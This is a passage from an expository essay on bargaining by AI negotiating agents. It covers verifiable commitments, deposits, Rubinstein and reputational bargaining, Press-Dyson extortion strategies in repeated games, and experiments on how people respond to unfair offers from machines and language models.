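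Suppose a seller's agent estimates that a camera is worth 300 to the buyer, while the buyer's agent estimates 250. Both are instructed to let the buyer keep 20% of that value. The seller's agent asks for 240, but the buyer's agent will pay at most 200, so they don't trade even though they follow the same rule. Execution attestation would show that the seller's agent followed its rule, but the estimates would still differ. Signal attestation, which shows what information the agent received, might persuade the buyer's agent that 300 is the better estimate. It would then pay up to 240, and the sale could go ahead.

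The bicycle seller who wants 280 needs execution attestation, because the buyer already knows what the bicycle is worth and doubts only that the seller's agent will refuse a lower offer. But Xie's model assumes that principals cannot costlessly override their agents once the agents have received their private information. An attestation that the agent is currently running "reject anything below 280" doesn't show that this assumption holds. The code would also have to block changes until the offer expired, and the attestation would have to cover that block. Even then, the seller could message the buyer personally and sell the bicycle for 250, since the agent doesn't control the bicycle.

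To establish a pricing claim, a seller may have to prove what the principal authorised, what data the agent used and what code produced the offer. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of the three, so covering 90% of each leaves only about 73% of the claim verified.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol handles authorisation with signed mandates that record what the user intends to buy and what is in the cart, and it keeps these separate from the payment. A buyer's agent could show a seller a mandate with a ceiling of 230. But if the buyer can sign a higher one the same afternoon, the mandate is a weak commitment, unlike the board's limit in Schelling's house example.

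Better verification need not lead to harder bargaining, because a seller may also use it to reassure a wary buyer that its agent is restrained. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller who cannot prove anything prices flexibly, and the buyer responds by giving their agent a strict minimum share. Once the seller can prove that its agent follows a restrained rule, it adopts one, and the buyer relaxes the minimum. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example is not evidence of how often it would.

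### Deposits, published tests and track records

A deposit can partly replace proof of a commitment. The bicycle seller could put 60 into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. The seller would lose the deposit after any sale below 280. Selling at 250 would then gain the seller 50 but lose 60, so the seller would rather refuse. This is Schelling's bet, except that no person holds the money, so the buyer has no holder to bribe or pressure. The buyer can inspect the contract, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can also inspect each other, much like Tennenholtz's programs.

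The contract still depends on having the correct sale price. That price is available to it when the item is a digital asset traded on the same blockchain. With a bicycle, the two parties could record a price of 280 and the seller could hand back 30 in cash, making the real price 250. An escrow agent, a third party who holds the deposit until the terms are met, faces the same problem.

Ordinary law can enforce some conditional promises without this technology. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. In some pricing games, this promise makes the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, because a rival who cuts prices gains no customers. Customers can hold the shop to its promise, so a shop's AI agent could rely on such a clause without proving anything about its code.

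A provider could also publish how its negotiating agents behave. If it trained them never to misstate their authority, and buyers had reason to trust the training, buyers would have some reason to believe an agent that said "I am not authorised to go below 280". But the seller could still write 280 into the prompt while planning to override it later, and the agent would honestly repeat that limit. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists several ways advanced AIs might make commitments verifiable, including an auditable specification of the AI's behaviour and interpretability tools, which examine its internal workings. The paper's bargaining model assumes that commitments are fully credible.

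A more basic limitation of published test results is that they are convincing only if the agent cannot tell the tests from real negotiations. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the possible outcomes (leaving aside randomised choices) are the same as those of the ordinary game without readable programs. Their example is black-box testing, where the opponent sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, and the program can behave differently on all others.

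A record of real negotiations avoids that problem. Suppose a buyer can see that an agent refused all 14 offers it received below its limit, and that its owner never conceded afterwards. If the chance of giving way on each offer were above 0.2, 14 refusals in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the buyer would have fair evidence that a demand for 80 out of 100 is serious. A retailer can build up this record by accepting some lost sales, but someone selling one bicycle can't.

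The record also has to stay attached to the same agent. In Xie's model, concern for future business no longer restrains a seller who can reset their identity. Similarly, if a firm replaces its model or changes its pricing policy under the same name, the old refusals may be poor evidence of how the new agent will behave. *Paying to Know* suggests backing reputation with a deposit for paid product reviewers, who lose standing and future earnings if later outcomes contradict them.

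Even a perfect proof of commitment has no effect on a counterpart who refuses to read it. DiGiovanni describes an AI that blocks itself from learning about the other side's commitments, to show that committing early cannot influence it. A buyer could do something similar by sending an agent with a fixed maximum of 230 and no ability to read attestations. If the seller committed to 280 without finding this out in time, the seller would lose the sale.

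## Patience, stubbornness and extortion in long or repeated dealings

A buyer may end up paying close to 280 even if they doubt that anything binds the seller's agent to that price. When two sides can keep exchanging offers, or will deal with each other again, an agent can press hard without any formal commitment. It costs little to keep running, the other side may mistake it for an agent that never concedes, and it can apply one rule to the same partner hundreds of times.

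### The cost of another round

The standard model of haggling over time is Rubinstein's, from 1982. Two parties take turns to propose a split of the surplus, and the one who hears a proposal either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Waiting is costly. A share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now, so a party with a δ of 0.9 loses a tenth of the value with every round. If both sides know both fractions and there is no final round, the party that proposes first gets

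(1 − δ₁δ₂)⁻¹ × (1 − δ₂), or (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

of the surplus, as Fanning and Wolitzky explain in *Reputational Bargaining* (2020), a survey of later work. The first proposer offers the other side exactly what waiting is worth to it. Let *x* be the first party's share when it proposes and *y* the second party's share when that party proposes. Then 1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*, and solving the two equations for *x* gives the formula.

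Suppose the bicycle seller's agent has a δ of 0.99 and the human buyer has a δ of 0.9. If the seller proposes first, they get 0.1/0.109, or about 92% of the surplus, at a price of about 292. The buyer keeps 8. A counter-offer would get the buyer at most about 9 one round later, which is worth about 8 to them now, so the two sides agree immediately. Proposing first adds little, since the seller would still get about 91% if the buyer opened. If both sides had a δ of 0.9, the first proposer would get only 53%.

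Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, list impatience and the risk that the negotiation ends among the reasons bargainers lose by waiting. A person selling a bicycle also loses another evening to messages with each round. An agent can send the next message for almost nothing while its owner does something else. The owner then loses less of the surplus in each round, which has much the same effect as a higher discount factor δ.

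The agent cannot remove the owner's other reasons to hurry, so a seller who needs the money by Friday has a low δ however patiently the agent writes. Faster rounds don't help by themselves either. If rounds take seconds, δ is close to 1 for both sides, and the split depends on how much each side loses per day relative to the other. The advantage also disappears when the buyer gets an equally patient agent, because with a δ of 0.99 on both sides the first proposer gets 50.3%.

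People may not bargain as the formula predicts. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) describes the experimental evidence as mixed on how far discounting moves demands away from an even split. A price of 292 would leave the buyer with 8% of the surplus, and most responders in the ultimatum game reject offers that low.

### Why a few stubborn bargainers have many imitators

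In Rubinstein's model, each bargainer knows that the other will accept any offer better than waiting. Abreu and Gul added a small chance that the other side is obstinate, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less.

Suppose that only obstinate sellers demanded 80 of the 100. A buyer who heard that demand would know that holding out was useless and would agree at once. But then an ordinary seller could also get 80 by asking for it. Ordinary sellers therefore copy the obstinate ones, and buyers can no longer tell them apart. If the buyer also copies the demand of an obstinate buyer, each side waits for the other to give in. The longer one side holds out, the more likely it seems to the other that its opponent really is obstinate.

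Let the two parties, *i* and *j*, demand shares αᵢ and αⱼ that add up to more than 1. In equilibrium, after any concession at the very start, party *i* gives in at the constant rate

rⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

Here rⱼ is party *j*'s discount rate, the proportion of value that *j* loses per day of waiting. It is unrelated to the override probability *r* used earlier. Party *j* could accept 1 − αᵢ today, so *j* loses rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) by waiting a day. If *i* gives in, *j* gains αᵢ + αⱼ − 1 compared with accepting. The formula gives the rate at which *i* must give in for *j*'s expected gain from waiting to equal this loss. If *i* gave in any faster, *j* would wait, and if *i* gave in more slowly, *j* would accept at once.

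Suppose the seller demands 80 and the buyer demands 60 (a price of 240), and both lose 10% per day. The seller then gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2/0.4, or 5% a day, and the buyer at 0.1 × 0.4/0.4, or 10% a day. If each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, the seller would be certain after 30 days of refusals that the buyer is obstinate, but the buyer would need 60 days to be certain about the seller. In equilibrium, both must become certain on the same day, so the seller, who is behind, gives in at the start with a probability of 78%. The seller's larger demand weakens its position here because the buyer has less to lose by waiting when offered only 20.

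An AI agent could reverse this result if it were more patient or more likely to be truly obstinate. In each row below, the buyer loses 10% a day and has a 5% chance of being obstinate.

| Seller's loss per day | Chance the seller's side is obstinate | Who may give in at the start | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Seller | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | Buyer | 91% |
| 10% | 30% | Buyer | 44% |

The last row means that owners of flexible agents can profit from inflexible ones. If a company sold agents that hold to a fixed minimum price, and owners rarely overrode them, buyers would have more reason to believe any similar-looking agent that refuses to lower its price. Abreu and Gul found that when obstinate bargainers are very rare but make many different demands, delay disappears and each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate. In the earlier example of a patient agent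 selling to a human buyer, the seller again gets about 91%.

Imitation can also weaken the effect. Fanning and Wolitzky describe Wolitzky's result that the other side does better to wait if bargainers who act obstinate for a long time and then concede are more common than the truly obstinate. An owner can create such an imitator with one line, such as "refuse ten times, then accept 250", so a buyer who meets many of them would learn to refuse eleven times. Wolitzky also calculated the share a bargainer is guaranteed against a rational opponent, without assuming that the opponent correctly predicts the bargainer's behaviour. If the bargainer's announced demands have a probability *z* of being binding, the guaranteed share is 1/(1 − ln *z*). For a probability of 5%, that is about 25%, which is useful but far less than 80%.

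### Experiments with stubborn computer players

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested whether people copy stubborn players. Two players each made a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each could hold out or give in. Some players didn't know whether they faced a person or a computer that never changed its demand. They made the computer's demand more often than players who knew they faced a person. Many still asked for an even split, and conflicts lasted longer than the theory predicts.

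Heggedal and colleagues let people change their demands during bargaining. The sum being divided shrank by 10% each round, and everyone knew they had a 25% chance of facing a robot that insisted on 70%. In the first round, 45% of people demanded 70%. Without robots, only about 11% demanded more than two-thirds, so most of the people who demanded 70% were probably copying the robots.

This imitation largely disappeared when either side could walk away and each would then get a third of the sum. The share of people demanding 70% fell from 45% to 13%, because a partner offered 30% would do better to leave. The two sides were no better off overall, since some people left when they would have earned more by staying. Still, a good alternative seems to protect people from stubborn agents. A shopper who can buy the same television elsewhere has this protection, but a customer seeking a refund usually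 doesn't, because they can deal only with the shop that has their money.

### A strategy that enforces an unequal split

Another way to apply pressure requires many rounds with the same partner. Suppose the two programmers in Tennenholtz's disk-space example, a prisoner's dilemma, repeatedly decide whether to share and don't know which round will be the last. Cooperating can then be in each programmer's interest, because each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

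Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that one player can use such a game to enforce an unequal split. Call the extorting player X and the partner Y. X's strategy fixes the relation

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X and s_Y are the average scores and P is the score when neither shares, here 1. The extortion factor χ sets how unequal the split is. With a χ of 3, X gains three times as much as Y above the score of 1, whatever Y does. To enforce this, X only needs to remember the previous round.

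| Previous round | X's score | Y's score | (X's score − 1) − 3 × (Y's score − 1) | Chance that X shares next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shared | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only X shared | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only Y shared | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither shared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants, but it can be explained more simply using the table. To set its chance of sharing next, X takes its own last move, counted as 1 for sharing and 0 for refusing, and adds the number in the fourth column divided by 26. After both share, for example, X's chance of sharing again is 1 − 4/26. X's rate of sharing can't rise or fall forever, so these adjustments must average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means X's average gain is three times Y's. Y can change how often each row occurs but can't change the column's average.

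Y does best by always sharing. X then shares in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns about 3.73 per round, while Y earns about 1.91. If Y always refuses, each earns about 1 per round. This kind of extortion is hard bargaining, not coercion in the sense used here, because Y can always get about as much as if the two had never cooperated.

X can't raise χ without limit, because as χ grows, X's best score approaches 4.33 but Y's approaches 1, leaving Y with less and less reason to share. A longer memory doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson showed that for any long-memory strategy Y might use, some short-memory strategy does at least as well against X.

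Y may still refuse to share in the hope of making X adopt a fairer strategy. Press and Dyson compared this to rejecting an unfair offer in an ultimatum game. If X has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", as with an unattended program, resistance achieves nothing. But if the program's owner reviews the results every week, Y has a reason to resist until the next review.

### When programs extorted people

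In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program. The students did not know that their partner was a program or how many rounds there would be. Some faced an extorting strategy and others a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than its partner in the long run. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data, players earned 30 cents each when both cooperated and 10 cents each when neither did.

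The extorting programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. The strongest extorter, with a χ of 3, made 19.2 cents per round, about half of the 37.3 cents it could have made with a fully cooperative partner. The strongly generous program made 23.7 cents. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extorters and 67.7% of rounds with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extorter never cooperated.

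These refusals cost people money. Cooperating 10% less with the strong extorter cost a person 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. The programs acted partly at random, so slow learning may also have contributed, but it doesn't easily explain why people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated.

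Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the same strong strategies with 256 students, who played either 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the students knew that they were playing against a program.

- When people did not know, generosity earned more than extortion, and by a wider margin over 500 rounds than over 60.
- When people knew but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same.
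- When people knew and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.943 points per round and generosity earned 2.263.

In the long games where people knew, those facing the extorter cooperated in 56.3% of the first 100 rounds and 75.7% of the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extorter averaged 3.127 per round, more than the 3 it would have earned if both had always cooperated. Some people never became more cooperative, and only half of the extorting programs averaged more than 3 over the whole game.

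Telling people that they faced a machine therefore helped the extorter, if they had time to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. But people may also have stopped resisting because they thought resistance would not change a program's behaviour, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The difference matters for AI agents because they act for a principal. A counterpart who cares about fairness may resent the principal, who keeps the money, while one who resists to change the other side's behaviour may think that the principal can still change the agent's instructions.

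### Extortion in commercial relationships

Press and Dyson's strategy requires repeated dealings, so someone selling one bicycle can't use it, but a retailer that deals with the same supplier every week might. Suppose the retailer's agent can pay promptly or late, and the supplier's agent can fill urgent orders or decline them. The retailer's agent could pay late fairly often, but promptly just often enough for the supplier to keep filling urgent orders. The mathematics would apply only if the payoffs had roughly the structure of a prisoner's dilemma and each side could see what the other had done.

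The power to leave also changes the result. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where the stronger player could replace the weaker one, people who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. A large retailer with many possible suppliers is in a similar position, with or without AI. Without such an advantage, extortion can backfire. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

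Ordinary code can apply an extortion strategy, just as it can enforce a price limit, while the language model writes the messages. It is harder to predict how a model would respond to extortion. The people in Wang and colleagues' experiment learned over hundreds of rounds, but a deployed model usually keeps the same weights and adapts only to the record of past rounds in its prompt. It may therefore respond quite differently, especially if that record is incomplete.

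Existing tests of language models in repeated games don't settle this. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with classical strategies and found that the models' wins and score advantage grew with the number of rounds. This suggests models can do well against fixed strategies in longer games, but not that they would give in to an extorter. According to the same paper, the wording of the prompt strongly influences how a model plays. A supplier could therefore tell its agent to decline urgent orders after every late payment, and the agent might keep doing so long after a person would have given up.

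*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tells its models at the start that they will play ten rounds. Extortion has little chance of working in such a short game, because the target needs time to recognise the pattern and has no future reward to protect in the last round. Supply relationships, by contrast, can last for years and often have no fixed end.

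Negotiating agents can also talk, unlike the programs in the experiments with people. An agent could explain at the start that it will pay promptly in about 7 weeks out of 11 if the supplier always fills urgent orders. The supplier would not need hundreds of rounds to work out the rule. But the supplier would see at once how unequal the arrangement was, and could refuse it as people refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

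## How people respond to unfair offers from machines

An agent that makes one offer and then leaves cannot wear the other side down or apply a rule over hundreds of rounds. The ultimatum game isolates this case, since its only offer is already final and a commitment would add nothing. If people still reject low offers less often when they come from a machine than from a person, a seller could profit from sending an agent without binding it to anything.

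### Fewer refusals when a computer makes the offer

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that people accepted low offers more readily from a random device than from another participant. The device produced each offer as often as human proposers did, so responders had no reason to think it was rigged against them. But Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, pointed out two weaknesses in the study. When people made the offers, participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning their role, which may have led them to see the proposer's side. And in one version the experimenters secretly made the offers themselves, which some participants may have noticed.

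In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003), 19 responders first met ten people who would supposedly be their partners. Then, in a brain scanner, they played one round with each person, shown by name and photograph, and ten rounds with a computer. Each round was over how to split $10. The human offers also came from a fixed schedule and were identical to the computer's: five even splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

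Everyone accepted the even splits. At the lowest offers, responders treated people and computers very differently.

| Offer out of $10 | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 47% | 16% |
| $1 | 61% | 34% |

The refusal rates for the computer's offers follow from the published test statistics, which fit 6 refusals out of 38 at $2 and 13 out of 38 at $1. Those tests treat every choice as independent, but each of the 19 people made two choices at each amount, so the evidence is weaker than the published significance levels imply.

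An offer of $2 out of $10 corresponds to the bicycle seller asking 280. If buyers refused that price 47% of the time, the seller would gain about 42 on average, less than the 50 from asking 250. If the refusal rate fell to 16%, the average gain would rise to about 67, making 280 the better price.

The scans suggest that emotion plays a part. Low offers from people activated the anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to anger and disgust, more than the same offers from the computer did. Participants with stronger activity there also refused more of the low offers from people. But the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so the scans can't show exactly what participants felt.

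### Punishing intent or disliking the result

The usual explanation is that people refuse low offers to punish someone for choosing to treat them unfairly. A random device doesn't choose its offers, so there is nobody to punish. A rival explanation is that people dislike ending up with less than someone else, however it came about.

The economists Fehr and Schmidt gave the rival explanation a standard mathematical form. A responder who receives *x* while the other side receives a larger amount *y* values the result at

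*x* − α(*y* − *x*),

where α measures how much they mind being behind. Refusing has a value of zero, so the responder refuses whenever α is greater than *x*/(*y* − *x*). For an offer of 20 out of 100, that threshold is 20/60, or one third. A responder with an α of 0.5 would value the offer at −10 and turn it down.

This formula doesn't depend on who proposed the split, but it does depend on whether anyone receives *y*. If a computer's 80 goes to nobody, no one ends up with more than the responder, and even a very envious person should take the 20. Both explanations therefore fit Sanfey's result, because the computer had no intentions and the game named no person who would collect its share. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by letting a machine choose the split while a person still gets the proposer's share.

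Falk and colleagues compared how people responded to moves chosen by a person and moves chosen by dice. Two players, A and B, each started with 12 points. A could take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, which the experimenter tripled. B could then reward A, or give up points to punish A, who lost three points for each one B gave up. In one version A chose the move, and in the other the experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine it, with probabilities copied from people's choices in an earlier experiment. A's points changed in the same way in both versions.

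B's responses were much weaker when the dice decided. In that version, 30% of the Bs acted selfishly, neither rewarding nor punishing A, compared with none when A chose. But on average, Bs still punished and rewarded a little after the dice roll. Intentions and outcomes both seem to matter, and a theory that includes only one fits the data less well.

*Fairness is based on quality, not just quantity* (Zenkić, Millet and Mead, 2023) later found much the same in three ultimatum game experiments with 1,303 people. Every offer was exactly half the money, but some were in inconvenient coins. In the first experiment, 25% of responders refused €4 in one-cent coins when the proposer would keep two €2 coins, but only 3% refused when both sides would get the same mixture. In the second, 32% refused 200 five-cent coins when the proposer would keep $2 coins. Only 2% refused the same five-cent coins when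 the proposer would get them too, so people mostly objected to getting less convenient coins than the proposer rather than to the coins themselves.

Only the third experiment, with 908 people in the analysis, compared a human with a computer. Responders could have €8 as 800 one-cent coins, while another participant would get four €2 coins. 17% refused when they believed that this participant had proposed the split, compared with 10% when they believed that a computerised roulette wheel had produced it. The other participant got the better coins in both cases, so inequality alone can't explain the difference. But 10% is well above the refusal rate for equal offers in the earlier experiments, which suggests that some people refused because of the inequality.

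Refusals fell by about two fifths with the wheel, compared with about two thirds for $2 offers from Sanfey's computer. This difference would fit the explanation that the computer removed both the unfair intention and the person who profits, while the wheel removed only the intention. However, the offers and participants differed too much for the comparison to prove this explanation.

People also consider what else the proposer could have done. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) describes ultimatum experiments in which responders refused the same offer at different rates depending on the proposer's alternatives. This may be why, as Falk and colleagues observe, politicians and business leaders so often claim that "there is no alternative". A seller's agent makes the same excuse when it writes "the system will not let me go below 280". A buyer who accepts the excuse has less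 reason to be angry, even if they would not have believed a claim that the seller was committed.

The excuse should be weaker if the buyer remembers that the seller wrote the agent's instructions. Unlike the result of a roulette wheel, an AI agent's demand is chosen by a principal who profits from it. If people refuse unfair offers to punish intent, a buyer has as much reason to punish a seller who orders an agent to demand 280 as one who demands it in person. The experiments with wheels and dice can't show whether buyers would see it this way.

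### Experiments in which machines did no better

In most of the earlier experiments listed in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people accepted more unfair offers from a machine than from a person, as Sanfey found. But people did not accept significantly more offers from the AI in either of the paper's own two experiments. More than 500 people took part online, each responding to 12 offers from an AI and 12 from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10.

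Treiman and colleagues suggest that the human partners in their study may not have seemed real enough. They represented people with plain silhouettes, whereas Sanfey's responders had met their partners, and in another earlier study an actor sat opposite the participant. If so, part of the classic gap between responses to people and to machines comes from how real the person seems. That would weaken the case for having an agent sell a bicycle online, where the alternative is usually a few text messages from a stranger. Participants also had little money at stake. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

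Knowing more about the machine also seems to make little difference. In Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues' *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), participants faced an algorithm that mimicked human behaviour, one that maximised its gains, or one that came with no explanation. They generally didn't distinguish between these algorithms, or between algorithms and people.

Two recent experiments found that people are less willing to accept low offers from AI than from humans. In the first, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) had people play the ultimatum game repeatedly. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that their participants rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a human. They were less likely to reject offers in their own favour from an AI, so they were not simply hostile to it. In the second experiment, by Dvorak and colleagues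 (2025), responders raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer, according to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026).

People may also avoid bargaining with machines when they can. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Erlei and colleagues (2022) in which many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI, even when choosing the human cost them money. Avoiding an AI is different from rejecting its offers. A buyer with no other seller may dislike dealing with an agent and still pay its price, while one who has a choice may go elsewhere before hearing an offer.

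Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people consider acceptable in representative samples totaling 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. They paid participants extra for matching other participants' most common rating, which encourages people to report a shared standard instead of their own opinion. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person.

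In a related experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate each possible division of £10 was when the recipient couldn't refuse it. Some read that the person dividing the money had handed the decision to a language model. They judged the model's divisions less appropriate, although the most common ratings didn't change. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected lower ratings partly because people may think the human is using the machine to avoid blame for a mean offer. The ratings suggest that delegating to a language model doesn't make a low offer look more excusable, but they don't show what people would do with real money at stake.

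The newer results might differ from the classic ones because a language model seems more like a negotiator than a roulette wheel does, so people may credit it with intentions or blame whoever sent it. Ozkes and colleagues found some evidence against this idea, as their participants barely distinguished between an algorithm that imitated humans and one that maximised its gains. How experimenters present the human partner may matter just as much.

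In ordinary bargaining, people may also yield to an algorithm because they think it knows more than they do. In consumer scenarios by Shen and Jin (2024), summarised by Fu and colleagues, people moved their counter-offers less when they faced an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was larger among participants from poorer or less privileged backgrounds. The ultimatum game can't capture this effect because everyone knows the sum at stake. A buyer who is unsure what a used bicycle is worth might take an agent's price of 280 as evidence of its value and pay it, without believing that the agent is stubborn or that the price is fair.

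### Refusing in order to teach the machine

Treiman and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to test whether people behave differently when an AI learns from them. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. These participants rejected more unfair offers than participants who had heard nothing about training.

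This could be self-interest, because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. To test this, Treiman and colleagues told another group in the second experiment that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers, at about the same rate as those training an AI for themselves. They gave up small amounts of money to make a machine fairer to strangers, although they may also have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them.

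Treiman and colleagues' result suggests that people may hold out against an extorting program even if only someone else would benefit from a fairer version. A company could therefore provoke more refusals if it tells customers that its negotiating agent learns from their conversations.

### When a person gets the machine's earnings

When an AI agent bargains for someone, a counterpart who refuses its offer also deprives that person of money. Fu and colleagues tested whether this affects bargaining. In March 2026 they recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka and divided them into three groups of 26. People in the first group bargained with each other. Those in the second bargained with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, knowing that its points counted towards nobody's pay. Those in the third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could determine what another participant (the human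 beneficiary) earned.

Everyone played ten rounds of a short version of Rubinstein's bargaining game, dividing 100 points in each round. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counter-offer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of any later share by 40% for the first player and by 60% for the second.

If both players care only about points, the first player can take all 100 at the last stage. Those 100 points are worth 60 to the first player at the second stage, so the second player can offer 60 then and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to the second player at the start, so an opening offer of 16 should be enough for the second player to accept. Almost no players offered so little. GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers.

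The main comparison concerns opening offers of less than 50.

| Who made the offer | Offers below 50 | Accepted | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 102 | 85.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, earning for nobody | 129 | 86.0% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, with a human beneficiary | 126 | 97.6% | 3 |

People were no more willing to accept an unfair offer from the model than from a person when nobody received the model's earnings. When a person received them, participants accepted almost every offer. This pattern held after Fu and colleagues accounted for the size of the offers and the participants' characteristics. All 260 rounds with a human beneficiary ended in a deal, while 11 of the 130 rounds between people did not.

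The 18 refusals in the group without a beneficiary are hard to explain by envy or self-interest. Nobody was going to receive the model's 60, and a second player could not gain by refusing 40, because even a counter-offer that left the model with nothing would have been worth only 40 by then. Some people may have misunderstood the cost of waiting, but others seem to have given up money to reject an unfair split from a machine that had no use for the money.

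Fu and colleagues attribute the near-total acceptance in the last group to people's reluctance to harm the beneficiary by refusing. On this view, having a beneficiary does not make the machine's offer seem fairer. The same reluctance may have helped Fershtman and Gneezy's human delegates.

The reported probability that chance produced the difference, less than 0.1%, is too low. Each of the 26 people in a group responded to about five opening offers, but the main test counted every response as if it came from a different person. Four people who refused every time could account for all 18 refusals in the group without a beneficiary. If chance had put a few such people in that group and none in the other, they would account for most of the gap. The size of the error can't be determined without counting each person's refusals.

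The instructions leave room for another explanation, which is that some participants may have accepted out of self-interest rather than concern for a beneficiary. To avoid steering participants, Fu and colleagues never told them outright that someone else would benefit from the model's points. They said only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings. In half of cases it did, but that agent had played against somebody else. A participant who thought the agent was their current opponent would have expected to earn either 40 or 60 by accepting an offer of 40.

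Even if concern for the beneficiary explains the result, a real principal is in a different position. The beneficiary in Osaka was a bystander who had not sent the model or told it what to offer. The bicycle seller is responsible for the demand and collects the money, so a buyer who refuses to pay 280 hurts the person they are angry with. The finding applies more directly to an agent that earns money for people who didn't choose its tactics, such as one that sells donated goods for a charity. The offers were also fairly mild, and people who accept 40 out of 100 from a model might still reject 20.

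Ozkes and colleagues also found that people were more willing to forgo a higher payoff when the agent had a human beneficiary. This supports the idea that people care about the beneficiary, but it does not show that they would accept less from such an agent, because people can forgo money either by offering more as proposers or by rejecting low offers as responders.

### What people offer to machines

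An agent can also receive offers. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people who made the opening offer gave an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split 27 times out of 130 to people and 9 times to the model. Offers to the model hardly changed when another person benefited from its earnings, averaging 38.3 points with 11 even splits. The prospect of helping another participant may have made people more willing to accept an offer, but it didn't make their own offers noticeably more generous. Dvorak and colleagues also found that proposers offered less when a language model would decide whether to accept.

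People may offer less to a machine because they expect it to accept less, or because they feel less guilty about shortchanging it. The first reason would no longer apply if they knew the agent was tough. Treiman and colleagues mention an experiment by Russo and colleagues (2021) in which people offered more to an AI they knew would maximise profits than to bots that acted at random. What people know about a machine's behaviour can therefore affect how much they offer it, as the theory of delegation requires.

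People also seem to accept that a machine may reject their offers. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged a rejection from a machine no less appropriate than the same rejection from a human. This should help a responder who uses an agent to enforce a minimum offer. A human proposer who sees the minimum may resent it, but probably not because a machine is enforcing it.

A much larger experiment measured the effect of the AI label alone. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play in groups of three. Each group had up to two minutes per round to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labeled each opponent Human or AI, but people made every decision. Players didn't know their own label, so it could affect how they played only through how others treated them.

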